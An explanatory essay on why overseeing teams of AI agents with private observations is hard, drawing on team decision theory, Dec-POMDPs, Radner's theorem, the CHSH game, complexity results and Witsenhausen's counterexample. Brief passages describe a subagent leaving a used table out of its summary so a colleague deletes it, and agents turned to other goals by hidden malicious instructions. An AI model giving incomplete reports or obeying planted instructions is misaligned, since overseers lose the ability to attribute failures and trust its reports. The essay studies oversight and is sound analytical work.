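# Why overseeing teams of AI agents with private observations is fundamentally hard

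## Teams, private observations and the overseer's tasks

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code, searching documents, editing files and sending messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that developers increasingly put several agents to work on one task, in both research and commercial products. An overseer then has to set the group's task, check what it does, find out what went wrong when it fails, and step in where necessary. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, and the mathematics is much older than AI agents. In the 1950s, economists began to study groups whose members share a goal but not their information, starting with Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Control engineers and computer scientists later took up the subject and produced most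 of the hard results.

### An orchestrator and its subagents

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can hand parts of a job to other agents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) explains that the main agent starts a subagent with a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files but keeps its own conversation, and it reports back when it finishes. An agent that divides a task this way and collects the results is an *orchestrator*. Anthropic's Claude Code works similarly. According to product documentation cited in *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can consider at one time) and returns its result to its caller.

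The orchestrator decides much of what a subagent sees. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project in which agents turn mathematics into machine-checkable proofs, the orchestrator picks each subagent's role, instructions, background notes, files and model. The subagent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for orchestration, adds a restricted set of tools and a list of permitted file paths. In the same benchmark, a main agent that handles only text cannot choose to view an image itself. It gets a placeholder when it opens one, so it has to pass the image to a subagent that can process it and then rely on that subagent's report.

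Subagents return short reports to the agent that delegated the work. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the Codex documentation page for this feature, recommends that they return summaries instead of raw intermediate output, so that the main agent can concentrate on requirements and decisions. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a research system whose orchestrator never acts on the environment itself, the orchestrator typically receives a result summary, relevant files, and error messages or logs if something failed. Short reports are sensible because delegation would save little if the orchestrator had to read everything its subagents read, and with enough subagents it couldn't. *The Parallel Subagent Race* (2026), a practitioner's comparison of Codex and Claude Code, reports that an upgrade from around the end of May 2026 lets one Claude Code session start up to 1,000 subagents. That is a product limit and not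 a typical team size, but few users would read even a hundred transcripts.

### The model in words and symbols

Radner (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Common interests distinguish a team from the players of a game, who each have a separate payoff.

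A *private observation* is something one agent sees that the overseer or at least one other agent does not. The *overseer* is the person or system that sets the team's task, checks its behaviour, assigns responsibility for failures and can intervene. In the coding example, the human user is an overseer, and so, partly, is the orchestrator, which is also a member of the team. A *policy* is a rule that turns everything an agent has seen so far into its next action, and a *joint policy* is one policy for each agent. The *information structure* specifies who knows what, and when.

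In symbols, let s be the state of the world: the code, the data, whatever else bears on success. Agent i, one of n, receives observations oᵢ and takes actions aᵢ. Its history hᵢ consists of its observations and its own actions up to now, and its policy gᵢ turns that history into an action, aᵢ = gᵢ(hᵢ). The joint policy is g = (g₁, …, gₙ). At each step t the environment produces a single reward r, the same number for every agent, and the value of a joint policy is the expected total:

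J(g) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, a₁,ₜ, …, aₙ,ₜ) ]

A joint policy is *team-optimal* if no other joint policy has a higher J. Adding rules to this model for how the state changes and what each agent then observes gives the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team that acts over many steps.

Mahajan, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. The world is in one of three states. Agent 1 can tell only whether it is state 1, and agent 2 can tell only whether it is state 3. Agent 1 goes up or down, agent 2 goes left or right, and the team suffers a loss (a negative reward) that depends on the state and on both actions:

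| State | Probability | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each agent has two possible observations and two actions, so it has four policies, and the team has sixteen joint policies. In the best joint policy, agent 1 goes up in state 1 and down otherwise, while agent 2 goes left in state 3 and right otherwise. The losses in the three states are then 0, 1 and 0, for an expected loss of 0.3. A single agent that saw the state exactly could do no better, because these are the lowest entries in each row. So private observations do not always increase the loss. But suppose we change only the information structure, so that agent 1 observes nothing. Its best policy is then to always go down, and the team's lowest expected loss doubles to 0.6.

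*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) maps language-model agents onto the formal model term by term. An agent's prompt is its observation, its context window holds its history, and its response is its action. A message to another agent is also an action. All agents receive one joint reward. In a deployment, the prompt would include tool outputs and file contents, which is where most private observations come from.

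It often helps to divide what an agent knows into two parts, as Liu, You and Zhang (2026) do in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*. *Common information* c is what every agent in the team knows at a given moment. *Private information* pᵢ is the rest of what agent i knows, so agent i knows c ∪ pᵢ in total. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) divides information this way for a team of writers, coders and reviewers. The task brief, accepted pieces of work, approved facts and a changelog are common, while scratchpads, to-do lists and short-term hypotheses are deliberately kept private, because a half-formed hypothesis may be wrong and mislead the other agents.

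### Classical, partially nested and nonclassical structures

The difficulty of a team problem depends heavily on whether agents know the information behind the actions that affect them. Mahajan and colleagues distinguish three classes of information structure on this basis. They count an agent that acts several times as a separate decision-maker for each action.

In a *classical* structure, every decision-maker knows everything that all earlier ones knew. For example, a planner, a coder and a reviewer have this structure if they work in turn and each receives the complete transcripts of those before it, including every file they opened. No information is lost from one to the next, so the three can be treated as one agent.

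A *partially nested* structure, also called quasi-classical, requires this only where one agent's decisions affect what another knows. According to *Dynamic Teams and Decentralized Control Problems with Substitutable Actions* (2016), an agent whose information depends on a teammate's decision must also have all the information that teammate had. Suppose one agent studies a database and writes a library for querying it, and another receives the full transcript of that work and builds a web page that uses the library. A third agent translates an old manual. The other two don't know what the translator has read, but the translator's work never reaches them, so the condition holds. It also holds for the two agents in the table above, because neither can affect what the other sees.

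Everything else is *nonclassical*, meaning that one agent's action can affect another agent that does not know what the first one knew. By this definition, ordinary delegation is nonclassical in both directions. A subagent may read forty log files and return two lines, which the orchestrator acts on without seeing the files. The subagent, in turn, acts on instructions without seeing the conversation that produced them. In a shared workspace, a subagent may also open a file that another subagent edited for reasons recorded only in the editing subagent's conversation. This classification is an inference from how the products work. Someone could dispute it where a summary lets its reader recover everything relevant behind it, but summaries are meant to be less complete than that.

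Most of the difficulty arises in nonclassical problems, where an agent's action can both change the world and convey information by changing what others see. Mahajan and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of these problems to the second effect, called *signalling*.

### Why one agent with full memory is easier

Ordinary control theory assumes a single decision-maker who has all the available information and perfectly recalls past observations and decisions, as Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2014), in *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control*, point out. Such an agent may still see the world only in part. But it can replace its entire history with a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief by Bayes' rule:

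b′(s′) = P(o | a, s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor in front of it reweights each state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent can then discard the observation. In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) credit Åström with showing in 1965 that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so nothing the agent discards would have improved its later choices.

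A standard puzzle in the field shows a simplification that is lost when a second agent is added. There are two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. An agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. Listening slightly reduces its reward and identifies the tiger's door only, say, 85 per cent of the time. After hearing the tiger twice on the left, a lone agent is about 97 per cent confident that it is there. After hearing it once on each side, its confidence returns to 50 per cent. In both cases, the agent only needs to keep track of one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left.

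*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes a version for two agents, in which each listens for itself and cannot tell the other what it heard. If both open the tiger's door together, the penalty is smaller than if one does so alone. The best action for one agent therefore depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has heard. One agent may be 97 per cent sure where the tiger is and the other only 50 per cent, without either knowing that they differ, so the pair has no single belief on which to base a joint plan. Bernstein and colleagues make the same point about Dec-POMDPs in general, that a team usually lacks the compact summary that makes single-agent problems manageable.

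### Two gaps

When agents have private observations, they lack information about each other, and their overseer lacks information about them. A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for the other. *Agent Team Work Zone* describes an experimental mode of Claude Code in which agents share a task list and message one another. This helps the agents learn about each other, but a user who reads only the final answer is no better informed than before. Conversely, a company could store every subagent's full transcript for its auditors while the subagents worked in complete isolation.

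The overseer's gap is also wider than in the classical theory. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) describes a way to solve team problems from the standpoint of a "designer" who knows how the system behaves and how likely each disturbance is, and who fixes every policy before the team starts. The designer observes no data but knows exactly what each agent would do with any data it might get. Someone overseeing language models lacks this knowledge of both the system and the policies. A model's policy is implicit in its weights and instructions, so the overseer learns about it from samples of behaviour. Those samples may also be condensed. For example, OpenAI says that Codex waits for all the subagents' results and then returns one consolidated response.

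Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a person can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, see enough of its actions and have enough control over them. For example, a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh expect several agents to be harder to oversee than one, because failures can also arise between agents, for instance when one does not ask for information it needs or passes on only part of what it has.

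Human organizations face versions of both gaps, and some of their remedies carry over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions narrow permissions, audit trails, and a separation of duties so that nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action. It also warns that agents fail faster than people can step in, and that many agents started from one specification can share a flaw. The shared flaw seems harder for an overseer to handle, because a reviewing agent is a poor check on work done by a copy of itself.

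### What the overseer has to do

*Coordinating* the team means choosing a joint policy that sets which agents to run, what instructions to give them, and how each should act on what it sees. A full solution is a team-optimal joint policy. A weaker solution, which Liu and colleagues call an ε-team optimum, comes within a margin ε of the best achievable value. The overseer's own knowledge is of limited help because an agent can't use information that doesn't reach it before it has to act.

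*Verifying* means deciding whether a given joint policy meets a requirement, such as J(g) reaching some threshold or the chance of the team deleting a customer's data staying below one in a million. A solution is a correct yes or no, preferably with evidence that someone else can check.

*Attributing* begins after a failure. The overseer has a *trace*, the record of which agent acted, what it received and what it produced, and tries to identify the agent and the step responsible. One natural test of a correct answer is whether a different action at that step, with the other agents' policies unchanged, would have turned failure into success, but more than one step can pass. Suppose a subagent deletes a database table because a colleague's summary listed it as unused, and the colleague had seen a program use the table but left that out of the summary. Both the deletion and the summary pass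 the test. Deciding between them requires knowing what each agent had seen when it acted, so a trace without the private observations may not contain the answer.

### What the theory takes for granted

Most of the theorems assume that the planner knows the model (the probabilities with which actions change the state and produce observations), that all agents pursue the same objective, and that each agent makes the best use of everything in its history.

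Language-model agents can violate each of these assumptions. Nobody has a table of transition probabilities for a software repository. An agent's training, or a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads, may turn it towards some other goal. Even the shared reward can miss what the user wants, because in Chen and colleagues' formulation it depends only on the part of the state that the system can access. Their agents may also fall short of ideal reasoning on long tasks, because an agent's history has to fit into a context window of limited length and the task can exceed what it can recall. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) test teams of language models on legal, financial, medical and software problems. They question further idealizations, including the assumption that an agent knows its own information and can simply report it. Teams did worse when members had to find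 the relevant facts in source documents than when they received the facts directly, so an agent can evidently have a document in its context window without knowing what is in it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of theorem. Limits carry over fairly well. If agent 1 in the table has no observation to act on, even ideal agents cannot bring the team's expected loss below 0.6, so worse reasoners cannot either. Guarantees carry over less well, since a proof that ideal agents reach the optimum does not show that agents that misread their files will reach it. Hardness results require the most caution, because they concern finding the best joint policy, or one provably close to it, for every problem in some class, whereas a deployed team only has to do well enough on the problems it meets.

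## Teams that act once, and when local checks are enough

In the simplest kind of team, which team theorists call *static*, each agent makes one observation and takes one action, and no agent's action affects what another sees. For example, two reviewers who read different files and each vote once, without conferring, form a static team. Agents in such a team can't signal to each other through their actions, so any remaining difficulty comes from the private observations alone.

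Marschak presented the team as a first step towards a theory of organizations because a team is a particularly simple organization. Radner and Marschak (1955) worked on the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*. This work appeared in a statistics journal in 1962, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. The theory covers both what each agent should observe and how it should act on that information.

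### Stuck with nobody at fault

Suppose two agents exchange files and each must choose between an old format, A, and a better one, B. Neither observes anything before choosing. The team's reward is:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0 | 2 |

The team-optimal joint policy is for both to choose B. But suppose both choose A. If either agent switches alone, the reward falls from 1 to 0. A joint policy is *person-by-person optimal* if, as here, no single agent can improve it by changing its own policy alone. Writing g₋ᵢ for the policies of all agents except i, the condition on a joint policy g is

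J(gᵢ, g₋ᵢ) ≥ J(gᵢ′, g₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy gᵢ′.

As Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni (2026) point out in *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures*, this is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which all players have the same payoff. A team-optimal joint policy is always person-by-person optimal, because no change can improve it, including a change by a single agent. But a person-by-person optimal policy need not be team-optimal, as the table shows.

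An overseer who examined these agents one at a time would approve both, because each is making the best choice given what the other does. To find the missing half of the reward, the overseer has to consider changing both at once, and the number of joint changes grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents that each have ten policies, there are 90 ways to change one agent's policy but ten billion joint policies.

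A lone agent can choose its best action separately for each possible observation, as Mahajan (2024) explains in *The common-information approach to multi-agent teams*. With ten possible observations and four actions, it has 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, but it can find the best one by comparing the four actions for each observation, which takes 40 evaluations. In a team, the value of an agent's action also depends on what the others will do, so this method works only when the others' policies are held fixed.

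We can still apply the shortcut to each agent in turn. In this *person-by-person approach*, which Malikopoulos describes, we fix every policy but one, find the best policy for the remaining agent, move on to the next, and stop when no agent can improve the result. If the team has finitely many joint policies, the procedure must stop, since each change increases J. It may stop at a joint policy like "both choose A", but it doesn't always. In the earlier example with three states, it reaches the lowest possible loss of 0.3 from any starting point, because only one joint policy is person-by-person optimal.

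### Radner's theorem

Radner found conditions under which every person-by-person optimal joint policy of a static team is team-optimal. Each agent's action must be a number, or a list of numbers, that can vary continuously. The cost (the negative of the reward) must be a smooth, convex function of all the agents' actions taken together. *Convex* means that if the team blends two sets of actions, say by averaging each agent's two actions, the cost is no higher than the same blend of the two costs. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) adds that the expected cost must have a lower bound. Radner also required the expected cost to stay finite under small changes of policy. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), that requirement rules out some applications, and Krainak and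 colleagues later replaced it with weaker ones. If the cost is strictly convex, there is only one team-optimal joint policy.

The idea of the proof is that, when the cost is smooth, the effect of a small joint change is approximately the sum of the effects of each agent's part in it. If no agent can reduce the cost alone, each of these effects is zero to first order, and so is their sum. A convex function that is flat in every direction at some point has its minimum there.

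For example, suppose two purchasing agents order stock separately for one warehouse. Demand differs from its usual level by an unknown amount s, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent i sees a forecast yᵢ = s + wᵢ. The errors w₁ and w₂ are independent of s and of each other, and have the same distribution as s. The agents adjust their orders by a₁ and a₂, and the resulting cost is (a₁ + a₂ − s)².

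An agent working alone should order half of its forecast, for an expected cost of 1/2. If both agents do this, the expected cost is still 1/2, so the second agent adds nothing. They can do better by adjusting one at a time. If one agent orders a fraction k of its forecast, the other's best response is to order a fraction (1 − k)/2 of its own. Starting from k = 1/2, successive adjustments give 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, converging to 1/3. When both agents order a third of their forecasts, the expected cost is 1/3, which is the lowest that a single agent seeing both forecasts could achieve.

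The best policies in this example are linear, meaning each agent multiplies its observation by a constant. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits Radner with showing that linear optimal policies exist whenever the cost is quadratic and all the random variables are jointly Gaussian. An overseer of such a team would only have to check a few constants.

In a team that meets Radner's conditions, it is enough for the overseer to check the agents one at a time. If no agent's policy can be improved while the others stay fixed, no joint change can help either. The overseer still has to know the other agents' policies when checking each one. Testing each agent in isolation would approve ordering half the forecast, which is correct for an agent that works alone but wrong for one with a partner.

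Smoothness matters as well as convexity. Suppose two agents run consecutive stages of a pipeline at speeds between 0 and 1, and the reward is the speed of the slower stage. If both run at 0.3, neither can raise the reward alone, although both running at 1 would more than triple it. The corresponding cost is convex, but it has a kink wherever the speeds are equal. Checking each agent separately is therefore not enough, and the overseer has to optimize their policies jointly. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows that linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can find the best joint policy for a class of problems with piecewise linear payoffs.

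How much of this applies to language-model agents depends on what they are deciding. Budgets, time limits and thresholds for raising a warning are continuous, and the loss from setting them badly may be roughly smooth and convex. But most of these agents' choices are discrete, such as which file to edit, which library to use and what to write. Letting agents randomize makes their choices continuous, but it doesn't necessarily make the expected reward concave, as the theorem requires. If agent 1 chooses file format B with probability p and agent 2 does so with probability q, the expected reward is 1 − p − q + 3pq. This is linear in each probability separately but not concave in the two together. At p = q = 0, where both choose format A, raising either probability alone still lowers the reward.

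### Two alarms

A team can also do badly under its best joint policy only because of what its members cannot see. Suppose two agents each watch a different alarm. Let x = 1 if the first alarm rings and x = 0 otherwise, and define y the same way for the second. The alarms are independent, and each rings with probability 1/2. Agent 1 sees only x and sends a repair crew to site a, which is 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees only y and sends another crew to site b, also 0 or 1. The team succeeds if the crews go to different sites when both alarms ring and to the same site otherwise. Physicists call this problem the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt.

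One agent that saw both alarms could always succeed, for instance by setting a = 0 and b = xy. Two separate agents can succeed three times out of four by always choosing 0, which fails only when both alarms ring. To see that they cannot do better, write a(0) and a(1) for agent 1's choices on seeing 0 and 1, and b(0) and b(1) for agent 2's. Success in all four cases would require:

| x | y | Requirement |
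|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a(0) + b(0) is even |
| 0 | 1 | a(0) + b(1) is even |
| 1 | 0 | a(1) + b(0) is even |
| 1 | 1 | a(1) + b(1) is odd |

Adding the four sums counts each of the four choices twice, so the total must be even. But the requirements call for three even sums and one odd sum, which would make the total odd. The requirements therefore contradict one another, and every joint policy fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases.

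Randomizing doesn't help, even if both agents can see the same coin flip, because the team's success rate is then an average over joint policies that each succeed at most 3/4 of the time. *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2011) proves that, for a broad class of team problems, signals that carry no information about the state cannot raise the best achievable payoff. Baruah and colleagues note that agents can exceed 3/4, succeeding about 85 per cent of the time, if they measure a shared pair of entangled particles, but ordinary software can't do this.

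Brandenburger and La Mura also show that ordinary randomness can help a team whose members cannot tell which position they occupy. In their example, two people must complete two steps in order, and neither knows whether the other has already acted. The payoff is 4 if they complete the steps in the right order, 1 if both do the first step, and 0 if whoever acts first attempts the second step. If both follow the same fixed rule, they can get at most 1. If each independently does the first step with probability 2/3, the expected payoff rises to 4/3. If each instead acts on one of two coins that always land on opposite sides, it rises to 2. If each knew whether they were acting first or second, the payoff would be 4. Subagents that an orchestrator starts from identical messages may be in a similar position, in which case telling each one its place in the sequence would help more than any amount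 of randomness.

In the two-alarm problem, the agents can't get stuck as they could with the file formats. By the parity argument, every joint policy fails in either one case or three. If it fails in three, either agent can turn those failures into successes by reversing both of its choices. An overseer who checks the agents one at a time would therefore reach a team-optimal joint policy, but the team would still fail a quarter of the time. Neither agent would have made a mistake, which complicates assigning blame.

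The failure rate also depends on how often the alarms ring. Baruah and colleagues show that, when the alarms are independent, the lowest possible failure rate is the probability of the less likely value of x times the probability of the less likely value of y. If each alarm rings 10 per cent of the time, this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The team achieves this rate by always choosing 0, so it fails every time both alarms ring. An overseer who looked only at the average would see a 99 per cent success rate and could easily miss that the team never handles a double alarm correctly.

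### What one message is worth

Now let agent 1 send agent 2 a single bit, the value of x. Agent 1 chooses 0, agent 2 chooses xy, and the team always succeeds. The *value of information* is the increase in the best achievable J when an agent learns something new:

V = (best J with the information) − (best J without it)

Each term uses the best joint policy for its own information structure, because agents may need to act differently to benefit from new information. With fair alarms, the bit is worth 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 of a success per run. With alarms that ring 10 per cent of the time, the same bit is worth only 1/100. In the earlier three-state example, agent 1's observation was worth 0.3, because the loss rose from 0.3 to 0.6 without it.

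For ideal agents, V is never negative, because they can ignore what they learn. For language-model agents, it can be negative if an additional document distracts them. Messages also use bandwidth, can reveal information to competitors, and require computation to decide what to send (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*). A message is worth sending if its value outweighs these drawbacks.

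The bit helps the team only if it reaches agent 2 before agent 2 chooses. If agent 1 reports x only to the overseer, or writes it to a log that agent 2 reads after choosing, the success rate remains 3/4.

### What makes finite teams hard

With two observations and two actions per agent, there are only sixteen joint policies to check. Computer scientists study how the work grows as these numbers increase, and they call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a fast method can check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved by a fast method.

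Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, studied whether two agents can always succeed without communicating, given a list of the acceptable pairs of actions for each pair of observations. If each agent has two actions, a computer can answer quickly. In the two-alarm problem, for example, suppose a(0) = 0. Then b(0) and b(1) must both be 0. But b(0) = 0 requires a(1) = 0, and b(1) = 0 requires a(1) = 1, which is a contradiction. Starting from a(0) = 1 also leads to a contradiction, so the agents can't always succeed. Each choice forces the next, so no search is necessary. But if one agent has three actions, ruling out one still leaves two to try, and the possibilities can multiply. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is then NP-complete.

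Few real teams have to succeed every time, so we usually want to know how well a team can do on average, which is even harder to determine. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that finding the joint policy with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard, even for two agents with two actions each and costs of only 0 or 1.

One problem they analyse resembles a common way of reviewing work. Two agents each examine different evidence and send one bit, "flag" or "pass", to a centre that raises an alarm only if both flag. The designer has to choose which observations each agent should flag to minimize errors. This is NP-complete even when someone who saw both sets of evidence would never make a mistake. It becomes easy if the two observations are independent once the truth is known. Each agent should then flag whenever its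 evidence is strong enough, so the designer only has to choose two thresholds. If each agent has 20 possible observations, there are 21 × 21 = 441 combinations to compare, instead of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Two language models that review overlapping files probably don't meet the independence condition, because whatever is misleading in the shared files will mislead both.

Tsitsiklis and Athans trace the difficulty to the gap between person-by-person optimality and team optimality. A person-by-person optimal joint policy is relatively easy to find, but there is no simple test of whether it is also team-optimal. By contrast, an overseer can easily check whether a given joint policy reaches a given score. Each policy is a table of actions, and the overseer adds up the costs over all pairs of observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, use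 such a table as the certificate that places the problem in NP. They also show that, with four actions per agent, it is NP-complete to decide whether the best joint policy never fails or fails for exactly one pair of observations, even when one of the two is known to be true.

These are worst-case results, and Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledge that average performance may matter more in practice. A deployed team also only needs a joint policy that is good enough, and many practical problems have structure that makes such a policy easy to find.

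Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in their earlier paper that finding the smallest number of bits the agents must exchange to succeed is also NP-complete, so a designer who wants them to share only what they need still faces a hard problem. Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest allowing some redundant messages, which can save a great deal of computation at the design stage. In the review example, both agents could forward their evidence along with their votes, so nobody would have to work out in advance which observations to flag.

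## Witsenhausen's counterexample and actions that carry messages

In a static team, no agent can affect what another sees. Most deployed teams are not static, because one agent's output is another's input. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that adds only this feature to a static team. Yu-Chi Ho, another control theorist, remarked that here "the simplest problem becomes the hardest problem" (quoted in Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010, *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*). The problem has only two agents, who each act once to control a single number, yet nobody has found an optimal joint policy for its most studied version.

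### One number and two agents

The problem runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a number X₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Agent 1 sees X₀ exactly and adds U₁, which gives X₁ = X₀ + U₁.
3. Agent 2 sees Y = X₁ + N, where the noise N is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. It sees neither X₀ nor U₁.
4. Agent 2 subtracts U₂, which leaves X₁ − U₂.

The team wants to end up near zero without too much effort by agent 1, so it tries to minimize

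J = k²E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²]

The constant k sets the price of agent 1's effort. Agent 2's effort is free, but its view is blurred.

If agent 2 also knew X₀, the cost would be zero, because agent 1 could do nothing and agent 2 could subtract X₀. Zhu and Başar (2026) prove this for chains of any length in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. So the team's cost is positive only because agent 2 lacks agent 1's observation. The information structure is nonclassical because U₁ affects Y and agent 2 doesn't know the X₀ on which agent 1 based U₁.

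Witsenhausen proved that linear policies, in which each agent multiplies what it sees by a constant, may not be optimal once one agent affects what the other sees. This was unexpected because the problem has linear dynamics, normally distributed randomness and a quadratic cost. Under those conditions, linear policies are optimal for a single controller with full memory and, as Radner had shown, for static teams.

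Radner's theorem doesn't cover the problem because the distribution of Y depends on agent 1's policy. Witsenhausen later showed how to rewrite such problems as static ones, in which no agent's action affects an observation. But the rewriting moves the dependence into the cost function, which is then no longer convex, so the theorem still doesn't apply.

### The best linear policies

Let agent 1 leave a fraction α of the number, so that X₁ = αX₀. Then X₁ is normal with variance α²σ², and agent 2's best estimate of it is a multiple of Y. The expected cost is

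J(α) = k²(1 − α)²σ² + α²σ² / (α²σ² + 1)

The first term is agent 1's effort and the second is agent 2's remaining error. Researchers usually test their methods with σ = 5 and k = 0.2, which makes the cost (1 − α)² + 25α² / (25α² + 1).

If agent 1 does nothing, α = 1 and the cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615. If it cancels the number completely, α = 0 and the cost is 1. The best linear policies are close to these extremes, at α ≈ 0.958 and α ≈ 0.042, and both cost exactly 0.96. Policies between these two are worse. For example, leaving half the number costs about 1.11. Zhu and Başar show that the best linear cost is 1 − k² whenever kσ = 1 and k is below 1/2. In the test case, the best linear policy therefore costs 0.16 per cent less than doing nothing.

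A linear policy achieves so little because it can only shrink or stretch the distribution. The result is still normal, and noise of about one unit blurs it just as badly unless X₁ is much smaller than one unit. Making X₁ that small takes almost as much control effort as reducing it to zero.

### Rounding instead of shrinking

In Witsenhausen's alternative, agent 1 moves every positive number to +σ and every negative number to −σ, so that X₁ = σ·sign(X₀). With σ = 5, agent 2 then sees a number near 5 or −5 and subtracts whichever is closer. It chooses wrongly only if the noise exceeds 5 toward the other value, which happens about once in 3.5 million runs.

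Nearly all the cost now comes from agent 1's effort. The average distance of X₀ from zero is σ√(2/π), or about 3.99, so the average squared effort is 25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99 + 25 ≈ 10.1. Multiplying by k² = 0.04 gives 0.404. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) gives the total, including agent 2's rare errors, as 0.40425, which is less than half the best linear cost.

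The team can do better by moving X₀ to ±4, which shortens agent 1's average move and still leaves the two values eight units apart. Zhu and Başar find that the best pair of values gives a cost of about 0.3648.

Using more than two values reduces the cost further. With two, agent 1 has to move a number near zero by about four units. Adding values in between shortens its moves but also brings neighbouring values closer, so agent 2 confuses them more often. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) reports that seven values, spaced between six and seven units apart, give the lowest cost, 0.1712.

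An earlier search by Lee, Lau and Ho reached 0.1673 with steps that slope slightly. The steps slope because, if agent 2 is going to subtract c, agent 1 does best to choose the X₁ that minimizes k²(X₁ − X₀)² + (X₁ − c)². This X₁ stops short of c by a fraction k²/(1 + k²) of the distance from X₀ to c, which is about 4 per cent when k = 0.2. Moving the rest of the way would increase the first term by more than it would reduce the second.

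The amount of slope depends on how heavily effort is penalized. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, explain the shape as a mixture of two policies. When the penalty is light, agent 1 should move the number almost exactly to one of a few values. When the penalty is heavy, it can do well by pushing the number towards zero by one of a few fixed amounts, which leaves most of the variation in X₀ intact.

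*Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) lowered the cost to 0.16692. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reports that a local search that Tseng and Tang published in 2017 holds the record, though improvements since 2012 have been small. The best known cost is therefore about 0.167, less than a fifth of the best linear policy's cost.

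### What signalling does

Under Witsenhausen's two-value policy, agent 1 uses 0.40 of effort, but X₁ has a variance of 25, the same as X₀. An overseer who judged agent 1 by how much it reduced the variance would conclude that its work was useless. But that work reduces agent 2's error from about 0.96 to almost zero.

When agent 1 moves the number, it also tells agent 2 where the number is, which is called signalling. Agent 1 has to trade off these two effects, because the move that takes the least effort is rarely the one that communicates the number most clearly.

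A signal helps only if the other agent interprets it correctly. We can see this by combining each agent's part of a linear policy (the one with α ≈ 0.958) with the other's part of the two-value policy:

| | Agent 2 multiplies Y by 0.958 | Agent 2 subtracts 5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 multiplies X₀ by 0.958 | 0.96 | 10.5 |
| Agent 1 moves X₀ to 5 or −5 | 1.37 | 0.40 |

If both agents start with the linear policy and only one switches, the cost rises, as with the two file formats. No other change by one agent alone can help either. If agent 2 multiplies Y by 0.958, agent 1's cost is quadratic in X₁ and its best response is linear, with the same constant. If agent 1 uses a linear policy, agent 2's best response is also linear. The linear policy is therefore person-by-person optimal, although its cost is almost six times that of the best known joint policy.

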